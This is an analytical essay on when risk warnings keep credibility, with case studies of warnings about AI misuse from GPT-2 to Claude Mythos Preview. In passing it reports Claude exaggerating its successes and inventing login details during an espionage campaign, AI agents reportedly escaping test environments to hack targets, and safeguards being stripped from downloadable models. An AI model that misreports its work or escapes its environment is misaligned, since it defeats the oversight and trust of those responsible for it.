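Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening and would do $100 million of avoidable damage. Precautions would cost $2 million if everyone took them, and half of people will. The warning saves 0.5 × ($5 million − $2 million), or $1.5 million on average. If later warnings are worth $60 million and a false alarm would lose two percentage points of the audience, the expected credibility cost is 0.95 × 0.02 × $60 million, or $1.14 million, so the agency should warn. A loss of five points would raise that cost to $2.85 million, which is too much to justify the warning. The expected cost equals the savings at a loss of about 2.6 points.

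Silence can also damage credibility. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. *Forecaster's Dilemma* recounts that a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Few missed events end in court, but the rule should still count the credibility an agency loses when it misses one. If an attack that came without a warning would lose the agency 20 percentage points of its audience, that adds 5% × 20% × $60 million, or $0.6 million, to the expected benefit of warning. The agency should then warn unless a false alarm would lose it more than about 3.7 points.

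The decision depends heavily on d, which nobody seems to have measured for technological warnings. Most of the weather studies suggest that d is small for a single false alarm. A model of flood warnings gives some reason to think that trust matters more when the danger is unfamiliar. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) assumes that people prepare partly because they remember past floods and partly because they trust the warnings. In its simulations, trust mattered more in societies where floods were rare, because people there had fewer memories to rely on. People have no memories of an undocumented threat. But the model assumes the cry-wolf effect, so its results can't be evidence that false alarms reduce trust.

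Forecasters worried about false alarms could wait for a higher probability before warning. Roulston and Smith calculated when waiting lowers the total expected cost, assuming that more people respond if forecasters warn only when they are more confident. Suppose acting costs 1% of the potential loss, every forecast probability is equally common, and people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. By their formula, about 40% of people would respond if forecasters warned at 1%, and about 79% if they warned only at 30%. The higher threshold cuts the total expected cost by about half, even though forecasters give no warning of many real dangers. In the simplest version of the model, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for its early warnings of severe weather.

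The gain shrinks to less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give. These conditions probably apply to undocumented threats, so a warner who waits for confidence may give up most of the useful warnings and win back little attention.

### How to score a warner who gives probabilities

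If someone gives twenty independent warnings and puts each at 5%, the chance that all twenty pass without harm is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so that outcome would be unremarkable. If the warner had put each at 50%, the chance would be about one in a million, and the same outcome would ruin the warner's credibility. Four or more warnings coming true would suggest that the 5% estimates were too low, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if they were right.

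These checks measure calibration, but forecasts also need to distinguish high-risk cases from low-risk ones. If wolves come on 1% of nights, a boy who says "1%" every night is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless because they don't show which nights are more dangerous. *Forecaster's Dilemma* recommends proper scoring rules, which reward both qualities and give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe.

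The average squared error is a proper scoring rule, but it barely penalises people who deny rare dangers. If a risk is 5%, someone who says 5% has an expected error of 0.0475, and someone who says it can't happen has an expected error of 0.05. The logarithmic score, also proper, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out something that then happens. It is the better choice for disasters, where flat denial is the most serious mistake.

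None of this works on a vague warning, such as "hackers could attack the power grid". No outcome can count for or against it, so a listener who keeps records never has a reason to trust the speaker more. A warning that can be scored names an event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 10% chance that American police will verify a rigged phone charger by the end of 2028.

### Why people discount a warner who wants something different

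People may also doubt a well-informed warner because they think the warner wants more precautions than they do. An agency that takes the blame for missed attacks but does not pay for precautions is in this position, as are companies that sell the remedy. People may have similar doubts about an AI company that warns about its own models.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a warner can credibly say when they want more precautions than the public does. Suppose a danger deserves anything from $0 to $100 million of precautions, with every amount equally likely, and everyone knows that the warner wants to spend $10 million more than the public does. If people believed exact figures, the warner would add $10 million to each one. People would learn to subtract $10 million, the warner would add $20 million, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

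The warner can still credibly say "small" for dangers that deserve less than $30 million and "large" for the rest. The public responds with the average of each range, $15 million or $65 million. At exactly $30 million the warner would like $40 million, which is $25 million away from either response, so the warner gains nothing by misreporting. If the warner wanted $25 million or more above what the public wants, the public would ignore everything the warner said. On average the exaggeration doesn't mislead the public, and the warner would do better by finding a way to commit to honest figures.

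*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that the result changes if some listeners believe what they hear. Suppose the danger justifies spending $50 million, the warner wants people to spend $60 million on average, and the warner can claim any amount. If half the audience is credulous, the warner claims $70 million. Credulous people spend that much, while experienced listeners work out the truth and spend $50 million. If only a tenth of the audience is credulous, the warner must claim $150 million to reach the same average. Scepticism can therefore make warnings more extreme. It also hurts anyone who speaks plainly, because listeners used to subtracting $20 million will hear an honest $50 million as $30 million.

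This may be why self-interest did so little to stop the Michelangelo scare. Experienced people could discount McAfee's figure of five million, but enough others believed it that shops sold out of antivirus software.

Listeners often don't know what a warner wants and have to judge from past behaviour. In the models in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a source becomes credible by being consistently accurate and useful. A dishonest source has the same reason to be accurate, until it can gain more from one big lie than from keeping its reputation. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) adds that if even honest sources are sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead people repeatedly without their ever being sure of it. This kind of deception is especially hard to detect in warnings about unlikely threats, because honest warnings about them often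 don't come true either.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses a model to show that suspicion also harms honest experts. As an illustration, suppose an expert is right 90% of the time about a danger that people think has a 50% chance of being real. If they know the expert is honest, a warning raises their estimate to 90%. If they think there is a 50% chance that the expert is an alarmist who would warn whatever the evidence, the warning raises it only to 63%.

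A warning lowers the expert's reputation even if it is correct. If the danger is real, the chance that the expert is honest drops from 50% to 47%, because an alarmist would certainly have warned too. If the danger is not real, the chance drops to 9%. An honest expert who wants people to listen next time has a reason to withhold a true warning. Morris proves that if experts care enough about their reputations, their advice carries no information.

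Experts can lose credibility even when their motives are honest. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, experts tended to recommend whatever the decision maker already favoured, even when everyone knew the experts were unbiased, and decision makers discounted the advice. In *Communication Failure* (2026), Colo and Pommey consider an expert who wants the best for everyone. If each of a thousand polluters suffers only a thousandth of the damage it causes, the expert will want far larger cuts than any polluter would choose alone. The polluters know that the expert could do good by exaggerating, so they ignore even accurate reports.

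Colo and Pommey apply this argument to climate change and cite survey research in which people judged a source largely by whether it seemed to share their interests. The argument would also fit a warning that asks people to secure their computers mainly to protect others. It fits the charger warnings less well, because a traveller with an infected phone suffers most of the harm. Its prediction of complete failure also seems too strong, because many people take warnings at face value.

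### Too few disasters to keep score

Most people who warn of catastrophes will not issue enough warnings in a career for anyone to judge their accuracy. If each warning gives a 5% chance of harm, then by the rule of three, about 60 independent warnings would have to pass without harm to show with reasonable confidence that 5% was too high.

One way to judge people who warn of such threats is to score their forecasts on smaller questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the questions, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Their scores therefore give outsiders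 little reason to prefer one group's view of the larger dangers. Even if one group had clearly done better, its skill at predicting next year's test results might not extend to judging the risk of a catastrophe.

When forecasts are related, a track record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests. Specialists had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the three results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would make the combination about a 1-in-740 event. But all three tests measured language models, so one unexpectedly fast advance could have thrown off every forecast. If the results always moved together, the combined chance would be about 7%, which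 would make this a bad but forgivable miss.

Warnings often depend on the same condition. Twenty warnings about AI-assisted crime, for example, might all depend on criminals finding the tools worth using. If there is a 10% chance that they will, and each crime then has a 50% chance of appearing, each warning has a 5% chance of coming true. The chance that none comes true is about 90%, compared with 36% if the warnings were independent, so that outcome is hardly evidence against the warner. If criminals do adopt the tools, about ten of the warnings will come true together, and the warner will seem to have badly understated the danger. A fair scorer would therefore count the twenty warnings as little more than one forecast.

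### Saving credibility for later

Saving limited credibility for a danger with better evidence may leave people too little time to act. In the earlier example, warning now about the 5% risk saved $1.5 million on average. Suppose the agency could wait a year, with a 10% chance that new evidence raises the probability to 50% and a 90% chance that the danger turns out not to be real. If only $40 million of the damage could still be avoided by then, waiting would save $0.9 million on average.

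Waiting also cuts the chance of a false alarm from 95% to 5%. In this example, that justifies waiting if a false alarm would lose the agency more than about one percentage point of its audience. If people could still prevent the whole $100 million of damage a year later, the agency should wait even if false alarms did not hurt its credibility, because waiting would usually save everyone the expense of a needless response.

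The case for saving credibility therefore depends on how quickly people could respond once the evidence arrived. Large banks needed years to repair their software before 2000, so a warning held back until the first serious failures would have been convincing but too late to be useful. A traveller, by contrast, can start carrying their own plug on the day police find the first rigged charger.

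## What became of earlier warnings about AI misuse?

AI developers have usually warned about their own models before anyone had recorded much harm, rather than save their credibility for later. Some of their warnings were capability warnings (that an AI system can do something dangerous), and others were misuse warnings (that people will use one to cause harm or are already doing so). A test can often settle a capability warning within weeks, while a misuse warning comes true only if somebody finds the system worth using, and the misuse is recorded only if somebody else notices it.

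### GPT-2 and machine-written disinformation

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version for researchers, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

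OpenAI supported its warning with a demonstration of GPT-2. The model could write a page or more of coherent text, but only about half its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI did not say that anyone was misusing such a model, and it admitted that other researchers could build one.

Larger versions of GPT-2 followed in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of the August version might change the plan to release the full model, but none came to light. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which accompanied the full model in November, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

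That caveat was justified, because misuse would have been hard to spot. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text, but if 1% of a website's posts were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. Nine months without a recorded case were therefore weak evidence that nobody was misusing the model.

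Some researchers thought OpenAI had overdone the announcement of GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the careful release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that somebody had to create the first ones. By that reasoning, the staged release could succeed as practice even if GPT-2 was harmless. But in its February announcement OpenAI had said it was withholding the model because of the risk of misuse, and most people who heard of the announcement would have judged it on that.

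Documented cases came about five years after the warning and involved much better models. In early 2024, OpenAI began reporting on state-linked groups and covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. Most of the campaigns reached few people. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a fake expert body in Israel that seemed to have reached "relatively small audiences".

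OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, the first campaigns it had considered high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

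The Russian operators secretly ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. They also spread fake audio clips, including one in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Their social media comments, which are much closer to what people feared in 2019, drew little attention (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

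The ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, although they also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for the audio. Human staff wrote most of the centre's research. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

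The 2019 warning was therefore early. People now do everything on OpenAI's list, but the warning was a false alarm for readers who thought it was about GPT-2 in particular. Withholding the model probably didn't avert much. Other groups had published larger models by November 2019, and OpenAI then released the model it had withheld. If only the restriction had been holding propagandists back, cases should have appeared soon afterwards.

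### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying content that "could destabilize societies". About half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections that year. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that the US presidential contest "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", and that experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Associated Press wrote that AI could transform American elections and "perhaps threaten democracy itself", and Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) cited that analysis as an example of press panic.

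These warnings had some basis in real events. That same January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The forecasters extrapolated from a few such incidents to a flood that would change election results.

After the elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in the magazine WIRED's worldwide collection of political uses of AI. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that half of the cases were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the supply. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, he argued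 that people share political fakes largely to show which side they are on, so they have little use for more convincing ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were judging their own forecast, though with data that others had gathered. WIRED's count included only cases that somebody had noticed, and it may have missed fake recordings shared in private chat groups. But even if journalists had caught only one case in twenty, the total would be about 1,600, which is still small for the whole world.

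Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably affected the result of that year's US election, but said there was too little data to judge its effect properly.

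Precautions against AI fakes cannot have prevented much deception if deceptive fakes are as cheap to make without AI as Kapoor and Narayanan found. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the vote. But many of those people probably wanted a joke, and anyone determined to deceive could have used another tool or ordinary editing software.

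The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a second test, with far more AI in use. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The midterm total reached $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

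Forecasters had expected this flood in 2024, but they had mainly warned about anonymous deceivers and foreign governments, and most of it came from American political groups as paid advertisements. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes scenes such as defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card, which look more like exaggerated insults than forged evidence. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one explanation, finding that political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. The fact-checkers and journalists who work to counter such content had expected more deception. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, note that many of the 2026 ads nevertheless did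 not disclose their use of AI, because the rules differ from state to state.

It is too early to know how the ads affected voters. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans suffered heavy losses. Those results rule out an effect large enough to have rescued the party that bought most of the ads, but not a small one. An ad that moves one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other changes the margin by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close race but far too little to see in the returns.

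Better safeguards do not explain the quiet outcome either. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, tested popular chatbots during 2026 and found that they reliably rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), Ahmed, who worked on the tests, also reports significant flaws in the safeguards. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic's description of tests in which several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

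Voters also used the technology less than the warnings might suggest. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Election officials told researchers they worried about losing public trust in the voting process. That harm would be slow and hard to attribute to AI, and counting deepfakes would not measure it.

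The forecast that a flood of AI content would threaten democracy in 2024 was a false alarm. The flood came two years later, in 2026. Whether AI content can decide an election is still an open question.

### Biological weapons and the claim that help "cannot be ruled out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest safeguards so far. It said it had not established that the model could seriously help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, but could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI applied similar precautions to its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for a large group of governments, noted that several developers had added safeguards because their tests could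 not rule out such help.

These statements are weaker than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, which described uses the company could imagine. "We cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, so no later event could prove it false. It could still be a bad reason to act if the tests were so easy that they could not have ruled out the danger for any model.

The tests available in 2025 gave some reason for concern. Leading models had begun to outscore specialist virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. In a trial by Anthropic, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. A RAND Corporation study published in January 2024 had found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but it used older models.

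Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site reported on a trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory tasks, about half with AI models from mid-2025 and half with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on some individual steps but was no more likely to complete the core tasks. This is only mildly reassuring, because so few people completed the core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of that size would usually have failed to detect it. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

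No verified case seems to have become public of an AI model giving decisive help with a biological attack. That alone is weak evidence, because such attacks were already very rare. If, for illustration, a small group seriously attempts one every ten years on average, the chance of no attempt in the eighteen months since the first of these warnings would be about 86%. If AI had doubled that rate, the chance would be about 74%. Someone who had thought it equally likely that AI had doubled the rate or left it unchanged should therefore lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 46% if there was no attempt.

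The safeguards make the absence of a recorded attack even harder to interpret. Developers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, added filters that block certain conversations about biology, and tightened security to prevent theft of the models. These measures may have averted an attack, but a year without one is almost no evidence either way, just as the lack of failures at a repaired bank was after Y2K.

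Models that anyone can download offer a partial comparison, since users can usually remove the safeguards. If such models reach the level that worried developers in 2025 and no attack follows for many years, it will be harder to argue that safeguards averted one. For now, the warning belongs with those about threats that may be real but unlikely, and nobody has enough evidence to reclassify it. Researchers will learn about capability from the trials much sooner than they learn about misuse from the incident record.

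### The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew

A claim about the present is far easier to check. In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security wrote a working paper about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2,800 incidents and attributed 80.83% of those recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

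The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", as quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group used AI. Other critics pointed out that it cited malware projects that had been inactive for years, and that it was unclear how its authors had decided AI was involved, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

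Even with good data, the wording would have been a problem, because a count of attacks by groups that use AI is different from a count of attacks that depended on it. If eight out of ten equally active gangs had each used a chatbot once to improve a ransom note, the first count would include all their attacks, or 80% of the total, even if AI had played no part in any break-in. Trade journalists then dropped the distinction, as had happened with the phone charger warnings. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure was not theoretical.

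Beaumont could refute the 80% figure because other people had better records. Companies that investigate break-ins were still finding mostly stolen passwords and unpatched devices, he wrote in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. But his conclusion that AI ransomware "is not a thing" went too far. Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used Claude to develop ransomware and sell it. That one reported case contradicts Beaumont's conclusion, but it doesn't support the 80% figure.

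Another episode that August shows how easily a demonstration can be mistaken for an incident. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first ransomware powered by AI. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, and ESET corrected its account. ESET had found working code and had not claimed to know of any victims, but the word "discovered" suggests to most readers that criminals were involved.

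The 80% figure lacked adequate evidence when it appeared, so people could fault it without waiting to see how things turned out. It was not strictly a false alarm, because ransomware did a lot of harm and some of the attackers probably did use AI.

### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported a case closer to what people had long feared. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations around the world, and had broken into a small number of them. According to the company, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of important decisions in each operation. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

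Anthropic had unusually good evidence because it could see the attackers' conversations with its model, Claude. It also weakened its own story by reporting that Claude often exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so people still had to check the results.

Security specialists complained that the report did not name the victims or include the technical traces that would let other defenders search for the same attackers, so nobody outside the company could confirm it. They also said that the attackers had mostly used ordinary, freely available tools and that the company had overstated how new the operation was. China denied involvement.

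The percentage is also hard to interpret. If a person builds the system, chooses the targets and approves six steps out of a thousand, AI has carried out 99.4% of the steps, even though the person made the most important choices. The figure measures how much labour the attackers saved, which matters because labour limits how many organisations a group can attack at once. It is not evidence that a less skilled group could have done the same.

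Other experts have since accepted that attackers use AI in this way. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI cyberattacks largely as hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-linked groups. The 2026 edition relies partly on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm that report.

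Still, this misuse warning was based on an incident. It seems to have been right that spies were using AI to do much of the work of hacking, but we have only one company's account of how much work the AI did and how much difference it made.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, so that they could repair their software first. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the company said that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The restricted release resembled OpenAI's decision of 2019, but the model was far more capable and Anthropic had a programme, Project Glasswing, for using the delay. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat the model,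 and the speed of progress behind it, as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones and reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the tests could not show whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems, as the technology reporter Tom Quinn emphasised. Breaking into a poorly protected practice network is good evidence of skill, but limited evidence that the model could break into a bank.

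Critics also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of security tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom some accused of being too alarmist about Mythos, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50". But in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he argued that the tests on which Mythos looked less impressive were not designed to measure everything that mattered.

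That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from writing a program that exploits it. At writing such programs, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. At the earlier pace, then, models would have been expected to reach this level in about November 2026.

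It was unclear how much better models had become at finding flaws, because spending on searches had risen at the same time. If an older model finds one flaw for every $10,000 spent, raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million raises the number found from 100 to 1,000 with no improvement in the model. Project Glasswing reported many new flaws, but it was also backed by more than $100 million. To separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending, somebody would have to give an older model the same budget and software and count the flaws it found.

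Later evidence is more about harm than skill. According to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found with AI's help, which is no sign that such flaws are especially dangerous. But most attackers did not have Mythos, so the figures cannot show how dangerous it would have been in their hands. GPT-5.5 is a better comparison, much as Italy was for Y2K, because it was widely available. Its launch was uneventful, which suggests that a model that does well on the tests both models took does not immediately cause disaster. The launch is weaker evidence about the skill at which Mythos was well ahead.

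The October Atlantic article that Political Wire quotes also referred to swarms of AI agents that had escaped their test environments over the summer and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. That would be strong evidence that AI systems can attack real targets, but it would not confirm a warning about misuse, because the agents were acting in ways their developers did not intend and nobody had directed them to attack anyone.

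Anthropic's announcement has held up in part as a warning about capability. The leap in exploiting flaws was real, but the claimed leap in finding them is unproven. The warning about misuse remains unresolved because the restriction and the repairs it allowed were meant to prevent the attacks that would have confirmed it. The restriction did not last long. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. If Anthropic's precautions did prevent attacks, they did so through a head start of roughly two months and whatever the safeguards have blocked since.

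### Which warnings held up

| Warning | Evidence when given | Recorded since | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019: people could use such models for disinformation | Demonstration | Influence campaigns from about 2024, two of them high-impact in 2026 | Early, then confirmed; false alarm for GPT-2 itself |
| Elections, 2024: deepfakes could flood and destabilise them | A few incidents | 78 known cases in 2024; $187 million of AI ads in 2026; no known effect on results | False alarm for 2024; early about volume |
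| Biological weapons, 2025: serious help to novices cannot be ruled out | Tests of knowledge and planning | Little measured benefit in practical work; no known attack | Unresolved; possibly averted or simply rare |
| Ransomware, 2025: about 80% involved AI | No adequate evidence | Isolated cases | Unsupported from the start |
| Espionage, 2025: AI did most of a hacking campaign | One company's logs | Experts accept semi-autonomous attacks | Confirmed in outline; extent uncertain |
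| Mythos Preview, 2026: a leap in hacking ability | Company and government tests | Real jump in exploiting flaws; unclear gain in finding them | Capability partly confirmed; misuse unresolved |

Warnings about what an AI system could do were the most accurate, because the people who issued them had tested the system and outsiders could test it too. Readers found GPT-2's text believable, and a government institute confirmed that Mythos was better at staged attacks. Predictions about the effects of a capability were much less accurate. The election forecasters were right that AI could produce convincing fakes. But they also assumed that deceivers lacked convincing fakes, which was largely wrong; that deceivers would rush to use AI, which was wrong for 2024; and that voters would change their minds, which is still unproven.

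Claims about how common a harm already is depend on who has the records. Anthropic had logs of the espionage campaign and drew a conclusion about that campaign. The ransomware paper made a claim about most of the world's recorded attacks, and professional investigators of those attacks could see it did not match their files.

The two groups differ less in commercial interest than one might expect. Companies with something to sell gave the warnings about GPT-2, the espionage campaign and Mythos, and contributed to the ransomware paper, while many of the people who were wrong about the 2024 elections had no product to sell.

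A modest claim also holds up easily. OpenAI named several kinds of abuse, set no deadline and said only that it could imagine them, so its warning was bound to look better with time. The election forecasters named a year and were wrong within it, so they lost more credibility, but everyone else learned something from the error. The 2019 warning would have been more useful to people defending elections or newsrooms if OpenAI had added that the first documented campaigns might be five years away, and that the operators would still be hiring human writers in the seventh year.

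## Have warnings about AI lost credibility?

Critics say that people who warn about AI have raised too many false alarms, and many add that AI companies profit from the fear. In polls from September 2026, most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies, but most also thought AI might threaten humanity. Nobody seems to have measured whether earlier warnings caused the distrust.

### The accusation

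In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Companies ignored it and kept releasing stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that the two warnings are very similar and that AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in the years between.

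Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that "there's a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates." He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that exaggerates its power. Jones says that none of the warnings of mass unemployment and loss of control has come true, and compares them to failed promises such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone in two years. The strongest version of this accusation is that the warners were repeatedly wrong about systems that anyone can now use, and that they benefited because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

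A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against most of these warnings, though. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. If someone had said 10% in 2023 and spread the risk evenly over ten years, there would be a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first three years even if the estimate was right. A listener who had been evenly split between that estimate and no risk at all should lower their confidence in the estimate only from 50% to 49%. If the warning had been 90%, their confidence should fall to about 42%.

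People who warn of extinction can accumulate false alarms but no confirmed successes, because nobody would be left to record a correct warning. They can therefore be judged only by their smaller claims, which have a mixed record.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's search for a failed prediction

A month later, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is herself worried about AI, took up Roose's remark and asked whether any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe had proved false. She first looked at five published versions of the accusation, including a Forbes opinion piece and a comment by Roose on his podcast. None cited such a prediction, although a good example would have greatly helped the critics. The texts the Forbes piece mentioned, including the 2023 letter, gave no date for a disaster.

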